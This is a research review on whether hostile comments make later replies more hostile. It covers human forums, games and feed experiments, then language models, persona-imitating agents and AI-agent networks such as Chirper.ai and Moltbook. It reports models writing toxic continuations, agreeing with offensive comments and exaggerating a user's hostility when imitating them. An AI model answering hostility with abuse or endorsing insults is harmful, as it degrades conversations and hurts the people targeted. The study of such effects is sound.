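The troll posts in Cheng and colleagues' experiment attacked a politician and her supporters, not a particular participant. An insult aimed at the reader might have a stronger effect. In *Contagion of offensive speech online*, Song, Lin and colleagues (2022) studied this difference in political swearing on HKGolden, a popular Hong Kong forum, from 2014 to 2018.

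The study considered four ways in which swearing might spread. A user might swear back at an attacker, swear at somebody else after being attacked, copy a leading member of the forum, or copy ordinary peers. Copying peers contributed most to the spread, followed by swearing at somebody else after being attacked. If that is right, hostility spreads mainly among bystanders, and a study of direct replies to insults would miss much of it.

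But the swearing was not randomly assigned. The period began with the Umbrella Movement, a 79-day occupation of parts of Hong Kong by protesters who wanted more open elections. A political event like that can make thousands of people swear in the same week without copying each other, which could look like imitation in the forum's records.

Records of individual users over time have similar limits. *Tracking patterns in toxicity and antisocial behavior over user lifetimes* covers almost 500 million comments on Reddit and Wikipedia over 14 years. Before 2013, users of both sites tended to become less toxic the longer they stayed, but after 2013 they tended to become more toxic. Users may have been picking up the habits of those around them, but the pattern could also come from changes in moderation or in who stays.

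### What happens when toxic posts disappear

Field experiments can test whether toxicity is contagious by hiding hostile posts from people and checking whether they write more civilly. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people who agreed to install a browser extension. After two weeks of observation, the extension began hiding toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group, without telling them. It hid any text that Detoxify scored above 0.3 for toxicity.

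Over the next six weeks the extension hid about 7% of posts and comments, which reduced the average toxicity of what people saw in the browser by 73%. The average toxicity of what they wrote fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. Each drop was only 0.13 standard deviations, because toxicity varies so much from post to post. The YouTube result was too imprecise to show whether toxicity rose or fell. People whose feeds were more toxic at the start changed more.

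The effect of exposure could be larger than measured, because the extension didn't work on phones, where people could still see toxic posts. It could also be smaller, because people can't reply to an insult they never see. If someone is always rude to one old enemy, hiding the enemy's posts makes that person's replies more civil on average, even if seeing those posts doesn't make them ruder to anyone else. A shift away from contentious topics is a less likely explanation, because the mix of topics in people's feeds hardly changed.

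Hiding hostile posts can also worsen users' mental health. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with 664 people, in which hiding these posts unexpectedly increased symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations. Hiding the same amount of randomly chosen material had no such effect. The most likely reason is that users felt lonelier, since the hidden posts often came from people in their own social circle.

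A much larger experiment suggests that people's existing tastes limit the effect of exposure. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, worked with an Indian video app similar to TikTok. The app replaced the personalized feeds of 2 million users with random posts, while 6 million others kept theirs. To identify attacks on India's Muslim minority, the study counted a post as toxic if it was political and Perspective rated it abusive.

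Users with random feeds saw 27% fewer toxic posts and shared 20% fewer, but when they saw one, they were 18% more likely to share it. Users who had seen little toxic material before saw more of it with random feeds but did not share more. Kalra used a mathematical model of users' choices to estimate that a 1% cut in exposure reduces toxic sharing by only 0.16%.

This is weaker evidence about replies than its size suggests. People who share a post pass on someone else's words, often to friends on another app, while people who reply use their own words in front of strangers. People's taste for hateful videos could be very stable even if the tone of their replies is easy to influence.

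### Toxic teammates in online games

Games repeatedly put people into new groups, which makes it easier to separate a person's habits from the influence of others. *Uncovering the Viral Nature of Toxicity in Competitive Online Video Games* (Morrier, Mahmassani and Alvarez, 2024) used data on almost 2 million players of *Call of Duty: Warzone* from September and October 2023. Software detected harassment, hate speech and discriminatory remarks in the voice chat.

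Comparing a player's toxicity with a teammate's in the same match would not isolate the teammate's influence, because the two provoke each other and react to the same events. The researchers therefore looked at how often each teammate had used toxic speech in other matches with other people, which the player can't have caused. If players are more toxic when they are with someone who is often toxic elsewhere, the teammate's influence is a plausible reason. Economists call this an instrumental-variable design.

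When all of a player's teammates used toxic speech, the player was 2.91 to 7.57 percentage points more likely to use it too, depending on the kind of match. The lowest estimate is for pairs matched by the game's software, which matters because friends who choose to play together may be similarly prone to abuse.

These increases are 26 to 30 times the average rate of toxic speech, but that rate was only 0.1% to 0.26%. Even with toxic teammates, players avoided toxic speech in more than 90% of matches. The method assumes that habitually toxic teammates affect others only through what they say. If they also play selfishly or give up early, some of the increase may be a response to that.

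The source of the hostility also matters. In *How do the effects of toxicity in competitive online video games vary*, Morrier, Mahmassani and Alvarez (2025) studied *Modern Warfare III*, another game in the series. They found that the effect of toxicity depends on whether it comes from teammates or opponents, whether a teammate belongs to the player's own party, and how the match ends. *GG or Rage Quit?* (2025) followed 1,358 players of *Dota 2*, another team game, from match to match. Toxicity carried over into later matches, and teammates had a far stronger influence than opponents.

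That resembles what Gervais found among political allies, but the similarity may be superficial, because a political ally usually insults the other side, while a toxic teammate may well be insulting the player. The *Dota 2* study also found that a longer break between matches did not reduce the spread of explicit toxicity, whereas CNN users calmed down with time.

### Negativity as a way to stand out

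In a study of more than 2 billion Reddit comments, published in PNAS in June 2026, Joshua Jackson and colleagues found that comments became more negative as threads went on and as communities grew older. This suggests that people don't simply imitate one another, because imitation would keep a friendly thread friendly. Negative comments also differed more in meaning from what people had already said.

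The proposed explanation is that people want to say something new. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2026), Jackson gave the example of a conversation about a film, where anyone who wants to stand out has to mention something they disliked. Complaints also vary more than praise, so they offer more ways to be original.

The newsletter article *Why Online Conversations Devolve Into Hostility* reports that negativity rises only slightly within threads, by about 1%, based on 115,961 threads with at least 50 comments. It also reports that 62% of communities became more negative over the years, while a comparison sample of news articles showed no such trend. When the researchers controlled for how unusual each comment was, the increase over the years disappeared, but the increase within threads fell by only 28%, so something else must account for most of it.

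In one experiment, researchers had 3,685 people post on a simulated social media feed in five successive groups, each adding to the conversation. When the researchers rewarded people for being unique, comments became more negative from group to group, especially if the feed had started out friendly. This did not happen when they rewarded people for fitting in. A wish to stand out can therefore make a conversation more negative, although the experiment did not measure how strong that wish is without a reward.

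In a hostile thread, imitation should lead people to write hostile replies, while the wish to stand out should lead them to write kind ones. The experiments by Cheng and Kim and their colleagues support imitation in that case. But in a friendly thread, a negative comment stands out, which would explain why the drift was strongest there. Both motives could well affect replies, with the wish to stand out mattering more at the start of a quarrel and imitation mattering more once it is under way.

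However, Jackson and colleagues measured negative tone, not toxicity. Avalle and colleagues found no general rise in toxicity as conversations went on, and human raters found none in the news comments that Yue and Vance studied. The wish to stand out therefore better explains why threads become more critical than why people start insulting each other.

### How large and how general is the effect?

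Toxic comments do make people write more toxic replies, though the effect on discussion sites is probably moderate. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, troll posts made trolling 1.3 to 1.4 times as common. The browser experiment implies a similar effect, since a 25% to 30% drop when toxic posts disappear corresponds to a rise of about 33% to 43% when they return. The ratio of 1.6 within CNN articles is a little higher, as expected, because that comparison also includes old quarrels. These studies measure different things, so they agree only roughly, but an increase of a third to a half is a reasonable estimate for a clearly hostile thread.

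An effect of this size usually dies out. Suppose that each comment gets one reply and that a toxic parent adds 12 percentage points to the chance of a toxic reply, the smaller of the two increases that Cheng and colleagues found. A hundred toxic comments would then cause 12 extra toxic replies, those 12 would cause between one and two more, and so on:

0.12 + 0.12² + 0.12³ + … = 0.12 / (1 − 0.12) ≈ 0.136

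Every hundred toxic comments cause fewer than 14 extra toxic replies in total. This helps explain how toxicity can spread without threads becoming steadily ruder. Hostility would keep growing only if each toxic comment caused at least one more on average, which at this rate would take nine replies per comment. A site that shows its angriest comments to the most people could come closer to that point.

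The effect appears in paid experiments, on news sites, on social media and in games, so it doesn't depend on one platform or method. But it is harder to say how general it is, because much of the experimental evidence comes from Americans discussing politics, and the effect varies with the amount of hostility and with whose side the hostile person is on. For example, a stranger's insult in a cooking thread may have less influence than an ally's insult during an election. Even in the most hostile condition of the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, where people failed a quiz and then read three troll posts, about a third of the comments were not trolling.

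## Does a single model answer hostile text with hostile text?

Early language models often replied to toxic text with toxic text. Later ones rarely do so when they reply as an assistant, but they can still be abusive when someone asks them to speak for an angry person. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier. Few of the tests ran the same conversation with and without the hostile text, so they show how often a model is toxic more clearly than how much a hostile thread adds to its toxicity.

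### Finishing a toxic sentence

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, split about 100,000 sentences from English web pages in half. They used the first half, about 12 tokens on average, as a prompt, which a model continued for up to 20 tokens. Perspective scored the prompts and continuations, and the researchers counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic. They drew equal numbers of sentences from each quarter of Perspective's scale, so 22% of the prompts were toxic, far more than in ordinary web text.

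Five models each continued every prompt 25 times. The first measure, expected maximum toxicity, is the toxicity score of the worst of the 25 continuations, averaged across prompts. The second is the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation.

| Model | Worst score, toxic prompts | Worst score, non-toxic prompts | At least one toxic, toxic prompts | At least one toxic, non-toxic prompts |
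|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 90% | 60% |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 88% | 48% |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 87% | 50% |
| CTRL, web style | 0.73 | 0.52 | 85% | 50% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia style | 0.71 | 0.49 | 82% | 44% |

All five models were more toxic after toxic prompts, but they were also toxic surprisingly often after harmless ones. The percentages look alarming partly because one toxic continuation out of 25 is enough. Suppose that every prompt in a group gives GPT-3 the same chance p of a toxic continuation. Then:

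toxic prompts: 1 − (1 − p)²⁵ = 0.87, so p ≈ 7.8%

non-toxic prompts: 1 − (1 − p)²⁵ = 0.50, so p ≈ 2.7%

On this assumption, a toxic prompt makes a toxic continuation nearly three times as likely, although the published percentages differ only by a factor of 1.7. But some prompts are riskier than others, so the true averages were higher than the assumption implies, and the ratio is only a rough guide.

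Two large models from 2021, DeepMind's Gopher and Google's GLaM, produced more toxic text when given more toxic prompts. In tests of Gopher models of different sizes, the larger ones matched the prompt's toxicity more closely. That makes sense for models trained only to predict text, since predicting a passage well includes matching its tone. Greater ability alone therefore does not stop a model from answering hostile text with hostile text.

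### From finishing a text to answering it

Continuing a text is different from replying to it. If someone gives a model like GPT-3 the words "Only a moron would boil pasta in Denver without", the rest of the sentence should come from the same angry writer, so a friendly ending would be a poor prediction. A reply comes from somebody else, who may object, laugh or change the subject. The results for GPT-3 therefore show that it could continue a text in a hostile voice, but they are weaker evidence that it would reply to hostile text with hostility.

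Researchers can get a reply from a model that only predicts text by formatting the thread as a script and having the model write the next speaker's line. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) did this with GPT-3 on 2,000 Reddit threads. They also tested DialoGPT, a small model trained on Reddit conversations. A classifier had marked the last comment as offensive in half of the threads. Five crowd workers judged whether each reply was rude or disrespectful to a person or group, and whether it agreed with the earlier comments.

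GPT-3 wrote offensive replies in 389 threads (19%) and DialoGPT in 179 (9%), both less often than Reddit users did. More worryingly, both models were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a harmless one. A reply of "Yeah, exactly" to a comment that calls the woman in Denver a moron supports the insult without containing one, and a classifier that scores the reply alone would probably pass it. DialoGPT's developers had removed threads with offensive phrases from its training data. This kept profanity out of all but about 3% of its offensive replies, but did not stop the model from writing them.

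The habit of agreeing probably comes from the training data. When Reddit users replied to offensive comments, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for harmless ones. Baheti and colleagues suggest that people mostly leave offensive comments alone unless they agree with them. A model that has to answer every comment therefore learned from people who chose which ones to answer. The figures are uncertain because the crowd workers who labeled the replies often disagreed about who was agreeing with whom, and judged about a quarter of DialoGPT's replies implausible in context.

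Chat models such as ChatGPT have a more definite role, because the software marks where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. After alignment training, their most likely answer to an insult is no longer what a typical Reddit user would write.

### Rare insults and risky prompts

Newer models produce much less toxic text from the same kind of prompt, though it is unclear how much of this is due to alignment training. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) ran 1,000 of the prompts that Gehman and colleagues had collected through two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B, 100 times each. Only 0.6% of OLMo's continuations were toxic, and most prompts never produced a toxic continuation.

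Goethals and colleagues attribute such low rates to the training that follows the text-predicting stage, but their paper links to the versions of both models from before this training. Cleaner training data, a different toxicity classifier and the choice of prompts could also explain much of the difference from GPT-3.

The average is low, but a few prompts are risky. One, which broke off after the words "band of merry Trump-", led to toxic text from Llama in 27 of 100 runs but from OLMo in only 3. Another, which ended with "Hillary might just be", led to toxic text in 19 of 100 runs with each model. Neither prompt contains an open insult, but both stop where one would fit, so they test whether a model completes an insult rather than whether it answers one.

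The researchers also hid individual words in the riskiest prompts to see which ones mattered, and hiding a single word usually brought the rate of toxic output below 5%. In a prompt about a call to fly the Confederate flag, Llama's rate fell from 9% to zero when they hid either the name "Bannon" or the word "Under". The effect of hiding "Under" suggests that rare toxic outputs can depend on small details of wording. A model that stays civil in one version of a thread may not in a slightly different one, so measuring the risk takes many threads as well as many runs.

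### Chatbots with hostile users

The bots in *Taming Toxic Talk* answered real people, which is much closer to an agent's work. Between August 2023 and April 2024, the researchers invited Reddit users to chat privately with a bot after moderators had removed one of their toxic comments. The bots ran on GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4, and they held 553 conversations, always with the removed comment in their context. Users were hostile to the bot in 21% of the conversations, for example by cursing, dismissing it or trying to manipulate it.

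In the 150 conversations the researchers read most closely, the bots never responded with anger or frustration. One user defended an insult by repeating it with a slur about the target's nationality. The bot answered that name-calling was not productive and offered suggestions for next time, which the user accepted.

This is encouraging, but it rests on few hostile conversations. If about a fifth of those 150 conversations were hostile, there were only roughly 30. A bot that turned hostile in 5% of such conversations would still have about a one-in-five chance of getting through 30 without an outburst. The conversations were also short, with a median of three messages from each side, and the researchers had tested and adjusted the bots' instructions beforehand. They did not compare the bots' tone towards hostile and friendly users, so they could have missed a slight change.

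Users did not always respond calmly to the bots' calm replies. Many found the bots condescending, especially in the first wave, when the bots opened by asking about the removed comment. Users were hostile in 29% of those conversations, compared with 11% in the second wave, when the bots were more casual and asked about online behaviour in general. Some of that drop may come from a new invitation, which changed who took part.

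### Models told to imitate someone

Asking a model to imitate a particular person can make its replies far more toxic. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,186 real X users who had discussed the 2024 US presidential election. Six models answered the tweets these users had answered. The models were Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and the small Gemma 3, two Mistral models with 7 and 123 billion parameters, and DeepSeek's V2 (7 billion) and V3 (671 billion).

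The researchers gave each model two kinds of prompt. One described the user only by an estimated political leaning, from −1 for the left to 1 for the right. The other gave the user's name, bio and 30 past tweets instead. Both prompts included the thread and asked for a reply of at most 100 characters that fitted the profile. Replies with a Perspective score above 0.6 counted as toxic.

About 5% of the real users' replies were toxic. When the prompt gave only a political leaning, a small share of every model's replies were toxic. When the prompt gave the past tweets, toxicity rose, most clearly in Google's two models, which exceeded the human rate.

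Nudo and colleagues then ranked each reply against the 30 tweets in its prompt. The rank is the percentage of those tweets that were no more toxic than the reply, so a model that reproduced a user's normal range of tone would average about 50. Nearly all the models scored higher. Google's models often reached 100, meaning the reply was at least as toxic as the most toxic of the 30 tweets, and the larger Mistral and DeepSeek models also tended to rank high. A reply can rank high without being toxic, because a slightly sharp answer can outrank 30 very mild tweets.

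The models exaggerated other things besides toxicity. When DeepSeek imitated Republicans, the share of its replies that took the Republican side rose from about 45% when it was given only their political leaning to 95% when it was given their past tweets. It also used the rainbow emoji almost 20 times as often as real users did. The models seem to have exaggerated whatever was most distinctive about a person.

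These results provide little evidence about whether hostility spreads from the thread to the reply. Both prompts contained the thread, so the extra toxicity must come from the added profile, which included past tweets presented as examples of the user's personality and tone. A hostile reply may therefore be a successful imitation of a hostile person. The replies based on political leaning alone are more informative, because they show that an election thread and a partisan role were not enough to make the models very toxic. But the study did not compare replies to toxic tweets with replies to non-toxic ones, so it cannot provide a reply risk ratio.

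An operator who shows an agent its own earlier posts as examples of style creates a similar situation. A few hostile posts among them could have a disproportionate effect on the agent's next post.

*Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* has the same difficulty, because the researchers asked ChatGPT what a particular driver or passer-by in a parking dispute would most plausibly say. OpenAI told Desmarais that the model was GPT-4o, which is no longer available. The researchers scored each turn by counting impolite words once and insulting phrases twice, then adding a point for addressing someone as "you" and an adjustment for length. On this scale, ChatGPT was less impolite than the people in the same disputes, largely because it swore less.

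Indirect rudeness such as sarcasm partly offset this, appearing in 27% of ChatGPT's turns and 9% of the human ones. For example, when a driver threatened to smash a man's glasses into his face, the man swore at him. ChatGPT, writing the man's reply, instead mocked the driver for acting tough over a parking space.

ChatGPT's impoliteness score rose by about one point every 15 turns. The researchers conclude that the hostile conversation gradually overrode the model's safeguards. But after each prediction, ChatGPT received what the people had really said, so accurate predictions would have become ruder anyway. Longer turns also scored higher, even without added insults. At some points ChatGPT asked for confirmation that the material was for academic work, and the researchers' assurances may have made it more likely to be rude.

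The best sign of contagion in the study is ChatGPT's prediction of what a newcomer to one dispute would say. The newcomer, a second driver, joined the quarrel by saying "Excuse me" and asking whether someone could please move. ChatGPT predicted that she would say "get a grip" and add that this was a parking space, not a war zone. She had not yet said anything rude for it to imitate, so the rudeness must have come from the quarrel around her or from a general expectation of how such scenes go, but a single case can't show which.

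### Coldness, defensiveness and weaker answers

A model can react to hostility without insulting anyone. *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* cites a 2025 test by Quan and Chen in which ChatGPT's answers to rude prompts were less engaged but not rude. Such answers would be closer to the curt reply in the Denver thread than to the hostile one.

Hostility may also prolong debates between models. In *The High Cost of Incivility*, Mangold (2025) had agents running on Llama 3.1 405B argue about 64 controversial topics until one said it was convinced or a moderating model judged that they agreed. In some debates, the system prompt told one agent to be toxic, while the other kept its neutral instructions. Debates between two civil agents took an average of 9.4 turns. The average rose to 11.3 with a mildly toxic agent, which was sarcastic and smug, and to almost 11.8 with a moderately toxic one,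 which belittled the other side. Mangold observed that the civil agents fell into defensive loops, in which they restated arguments, tried to calm the other agent and cleared up misunderstandings.

Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026) repeated the experiment with two smaller models in *Beyond Inefficiency*. A moderately toxic agent lengthened debates by 63% with GPT-OSS 120B and 58% with Mistral Small 24B, compared with 25% with Llama. A heavily toxic agent, which insulted the other agent, lengthened them by 74% with GPT-OSS and 143% with Mistral. Llama refused to play the heavily toxic role too often to allow a comparison. The researchers suggest that larger models may cope better with toxicity, but three models from three companies are weak evidence for that. GPT-OSS, the larger of the two new models, also did slightly worse than Mistral with the moderately toxic agent and better only with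 the heavily toxic one.

The toxic agents also won more often, in about 61% of debates with Llama, 63% with GPT-OSS and 75% with Mistral. An agent told to dismiss the other side's arguments as idiotic is unlikely to concede, and this alone would make debates longer and lead it to win more of them. The win rates therefore don't show that civil models give in to hostility.

The published figures allow a rough check. Dividing the percentage of debates an agent lost by the average number of turns per debate gives its concessions per 100 turns. This counts every loss as a concession, although the moderator ended some debates.

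| Model | Either agent, both civil | Civil agent against a toxic one | Toxic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5.3 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 6.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 6.0 | 4.6 | 1.6 |

Against toxic opponents, the civil agents' concession rate hardly changed for Llama and fell for the other two models, which fits Mangold's description of defensive debates. The toxic agents' concession rates fell much further, so the role they were playing probably explains most of the extra length and all of the extra victories.

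Rude messages may also lower the quality of later answers, at least in English. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) put questions to Gemini Pro, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-Chat and Llama 3 after a history of polite messages, rude messages or no messages. Software scored the answers on eight qualities, including coherence, readability and freedom from toxicity. In English, all five models scored lower after a rude history than after a polite one. The drop ranged from about 1.5% for GPT-4o mini to 9.5% for Llama 3. Asking politely after a rude history did little to improve the answers, so the polite newcomer in the Denver thread may still get a worse reply.

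The pattern did not hold in the other two languages. In Spanish, three of the five models scored higher after a rude history than after a polite one, and in Hindi, two did. The scores also don't measure correctness, so a model could lose points for a choppy paragraph about air pressure even if it gave the right boiling point.

Rudeness might even make answers more accurate. In *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, Quiroz-Gutierrez describes a Penn State study in which GPT-4o did better on 50 multiple-choice questions as the prompts became ruder. But the rudeness there came from the person asking, and a blunt demand may make the task clearer, which a quarrel between strangers above a polite question doesn't do.

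## What happens when agents answer one another?

Records from Chirper.ai and Moltbook show how thousands of agents reply to hostile posts outside a laboratory. On both networks, hostile replies are more common in hostile threads. It is harder to tell how much of the difference is contagion, because no researcher randomly assigned agents to posts.

### How the agents work

Chirper.ai opened in 2023 and resembles X. Once a person describes an agent's character, the software repeatedly prompts the agent's model to choose an action from a list, such as posting, searching, replying or following another agent. Hashemi and Macy (2026) explain in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* that each agent also has a memory of its own posts and actions. A rude reply could therefore return to the agent's context in a later thread.

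Most of the site's text comes from old models. In the data that Coppolillo and colleagues studied, Nous-Capybara 34B wrote 48% of the content, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 35%, and GPT-4 wrote 0.3%.

Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), each agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook every 30 minutes and follows it, which usually means looking at the feed and perhaps writing a comment or a post. The agent keeps no memory between sessions. Moltbook's instructions also tell agents to "be the friend who shows up", so some of the friendliness there may come from agents following instructions.

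*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents on the site.

### Toxic comments on Chirper.ai

Coppolillo and colleagues collected 10.4 million texts by about 75,000 agents and kept the roughly 8 million in English. They scored these with Detoxify and counted texts above the 90th percentile as toxic. Because this threshold is relative, a tenth of the texts would count as toxic even on a polite site, but the researchers report the same findings with a fixed cut-off of 0.5.

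The researchers could not see which posts an agent had read, so they counted an agent as exposed to a post only if the agent had commented on it.

Most toxic comments came under toxic posts, which allows a rough estimate of the reply risk ratio. If toxic posts made up a share s of the posts that agents answered, and at least half of the toxic comments came under them, then:

RR ≥ (0.5 / s) / (0.5 / (1 − s)) = (1 − s) / s

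The ratio would be at least 9 if a tenth of the answered posts were toxic, and at least 2.3 if the share were 30%. Either figure suggests that toxic comments cluster on Chirper.ai, but neither is adjusted for shared topics or for agents with hostile character descriptions.

### Does exposure add up?

Coppolillo and colleagues also argue that repeated exposure makes agents more likely to write toxic comments. They estimated that the chance an agent had written at least one rose steadily with the number of posts it had answered, reaching 100% at about 150 posts.

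An agent that never changes would produce a similar curve. Suppose that each of its replies has a 2% chance of being toxic, whatever it has read. The chance of at least one toxic reply among n replies is:

1 − 0.98ⁿ

The chance that an agent has written at least one toxic reply is 18% after 10 replies, 64% after 50 and 95% after 150. This chance cannot fall as replies accumulate, so the rise alone is not evidence of contagion. On Chirper.ai, it also rose with the number of harmless posts an agent had answered.

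The gap between toxic and harmless posts is better evidence. After the same number of posts, agents were more likely to have written a toxic comment if the posts were toxic. A fixed 2% chance shared by all agents can't explain that difference, but a preference for hostile threads among agents with hostile character descriptions could.

Two other results weaken the case for contagion. Posts in the most toxic 5% had no clearly stronger effect than posts in the next 5%, although worse insults should presumably be more contagious. The number of toxic comments an agent wrote was also almost as closely correlated with the number of harmless posts it had answered (0.745) as with the number of toxic ones (0.749), as one would expect if busy agents write more comments of every kind.

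### Two response rates and a prediction

To separate agents that react to toxicity from agents that start it, Coppolillo and colleagues defined two rates. For each agent, let T be the number of toxic posts it answered, a the number of its toxic comments under toxic posts, and b the number of its toxic comments under non-toxic posts. Then:

influence-driven response rate = a / T

spontaneous response rate = b / (a + b)

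Agents that were high on one rate tended to be low on the other, with a correlation of −0.81. The researchers conclude that some agents are toxic mainly when provoked, while others are toxic without provocation. They suggest limiting what the first group reads and checking what the second group writes.

The formulas may partly cause that division. A larger a raises the first rate and lowers the second, so the two tend to move in opposite directions. An agent with a single toxic comment shows this most clearly. Its spontaneous rate is 0 and its influence-driven rate is above 0 if the comment is under a toxic post, but the rates are 1 and 0 if the post is harmless. Such agents would produce a negative correlation even if chance alone decided where each comment appeared.

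The spontaneous rate also depends on which posts an agent answers. An agent with a 2% chance of writing a toxic reply to any post would have a spontaneous rate of about 90% if it answered 90 harmless posts and 10 toxic ones, but about 10% if those numbers were swapped, even though its behaviour would be the same. A fairer comparison would be between a / T and the number of toxic comments the same agent writes per harmless post it answers.

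The researchers then tried to predict which agents wrote toxic comments, using only the number of toxic posts each had answered. The predictions were right about 87% of the time. The published error rates imply that about 61% of the agents wrote such comments, so guessing "yes" for every agent would have been right about 61% of the time.

Exposure predicts which agents will write a toxic reply better than guessing does, but this may mostly reflect how much each agent writes. If every reply has a 2% chance of being toxic, an agent that writes 5 replies has about a 10% chance of writing at least one toxic reply, and an agent that writes 200 has about a 98% chance. An operator could still use exposure as a warning sign, as Coppolillo and colleagues recommend, even if it doesn't cause toxic replies, but counting an agent's comments might work just as well.

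### Agents that people made hostile

Some agents wrote toxic comments without ever having answered a toxic post. The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash check whether these agents' descriptions asked for such behaviour, and they concluded that most of this toxicity can't be traced to the descriptions. A later version of their paper gives a figure that fits this conclusion, with about 68% of the agents having descriptions that didn't ask for toxicity. An earlier version gives 0.68%, which would mean the descriptions account for almost all of it.

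Even 68% is probably too high. Gemini screened the descriptions for content such as hate speech, suicidal thoughts, conspiracy theories and sex, so it might not have flagged one like "a sarcastic critic who never lets a mistake go". Of the descriptions it flagged, 61% were sexual and 23% hateful. Some of the comments that Detoxify scored as toxic may therefore be obscene rather than hostile. These agents may also have read toxic posts that they did not answer.

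If hostile agents sought each other out, toxic comments would cluster under toxic posts even without contagion. Hashemi and Macy looked for such grouping among 32,000 agents that had written 7 million English posts on Chirper.ai. About 31% of the agents had written at least one post that Perspective scored above 0.5. The agents averaged about 220 posts each, so a chance of less than 0.2% that any given post scored that high would be enough to produce this share.

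These agents followed each other only slightly more often than they would by chance. On a scale where 0 means random mixing and 1 means complete separation, they scored 0.064, compared with 0.125 and 0.150 for two human networks. But this is weak evidence against grouping, because Coppolillo and colleagues found no meaningful link between whom an agent follows and whose posts it comments on.

Hashemi and Macy also found that connected agents' posts became more similar over a year, even among agents with no character description. This suggests that agents influence one another. But the researchers measured similarity of content in general, not toxicity, and they call their study descriptive rather than causal.

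### Conflict on Moltbook

*MoltNet* covers 148,000 agents during Moltbook's first month. GPT-5.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, classified each text by whether it showed open antagonism towards another agent. In threads that began with a hostile post, 13.7% of the comments were hostile, compared with 3.6% in other threads. After a hostile first comment, the share was 25.9%, compared with 11.1% otherwise.

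The first increase is 3.8-fold and the second 2.3-fold. When the first comment was friendly, hostility was already more common in the second comparison than in the first, probably because the second covers replies to comments. Such replies are rare on Moltbook, and many may come from arguments.

The lack of replies to most hostile comments doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that agents tend to withdraw from conflict, because friendly comments rarely get replies either. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 85.6% of Moltbook conversations no reply received a reply. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found that only 4.1% of interactions were reciprocal. To show that agents avoid conflict, a study would have to find that hostile comments get fewer replies than friendly ones.

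Ben Chaabane and colleagues found that agents commented more on negative posts than on neutral ones, averaging 1.54 comments per post compared with 0.43.

A simpler explanation for the lack of long quarrels is that, until about March 1, the checklist had no step for checking replies to the agent's own posts. Of the agents who posted, 91.4% never returned to their threads, so they couldn't answer insults left there. An agent on the Denver cooking forum that is notified of every reply might get into much longer quarrels, even if it ran the same model.

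### Does negativity turn neutral?

Ben chaabane and colleagues conclude that agents mostly neutralize negativity, but the neutral replies they base this on don't show it, because neutral is the usual tone of a reply on Moltbook. Neutral replies made up 53.4% of replies to negative parents and a slightly higher share, 55.6%, of replies to neutral parents. When the researchers shuffled the replies' labels at random, the neutral share after negative parents hardly changed, at 53.7%.

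The shuffling did change the other two shares. Of the replies to negative parents, 29.7% were negative in the real data and 19.6% after shuffling, while the positive share was 17.0% in the real data and 26.7% after shuffling. Agents seem to write more negative replies and fewer positive ones when the parent is negative. This looks like a modest carry-over of tone, though it could also come from shared topics. Very active agents account for some of the difference, since the negative share fell to 23.5% when the researchers removed the most active tenth of agents.

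Threads showed no sign of escalation. About 19.9% of replies to comments were negative, compared with 19.6% of direct replies to posts.

The researchers also tested whether negativity lasts from one day to the next. The average sentiment of posts correlated at 0.55 with the sentiment of comments on the same day and at 0.54 with comments the next day. They found little evidence of delayed spread, because the next-day correlation was no stronger. That rules out a large extra effect a day later, but some negativity could still carry over. A topic that keeps posts and comments negative for several days would also produce two similar correlations, even if no agent influenced another.

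The study may not represent the whole site, either. Its archive holds 1.5 million comments up to early May, but Zerhoudi and colleagues had collected 6.7 million by early March.

### Rare overall, but more likely in hostile threads

Toxicity is fairly rare on Moltbook. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) found that Moltbook discussions were less toxic than those in their own simulations with agents, which were much less toxic than real Reddit discussions. Zerhoudi and colleagues labelled 3.1% of about 2.5 million posts and comments toxic, meaning they contained harassment, insults, hate speech or demeaning language.

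A low overall rate does not rule out contagion. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 comments are in threads with a hostile opening post and that the *MoltNet* percentages apply:

hostile threads: 200 × 13.7% ≈ 27 hostile comments

other threads: 9,800 × 3.6% ≈ 353 hostile comments

Of all comments, 3.8% are then hostile, and 93% of those are in threads that began peacefully. If threads that began with hostility had the same 3.6% rate as the others, there would be 20 fewer hostile comments, or about 5%. A platform that wants less hostility overall should therefore focus more on the peaceful threads. But comments in the hostile threads are almost four times as likely as usual to be hostile, which matters to an operator whose agent has to answer there.

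Zerhoudi and colleagues overlook this when they discuss where toxic comments appear. They found that 29.8% of toxic comments were under toxic posts and infer that such comments often come from the commenter's own behaviour rather than from the post. Yet if only 3.1% of all comments were under toxic posts, the reply risk ratio would be:

(29.8 / 3.1) / (70.2 / 96.9) ≈ 13

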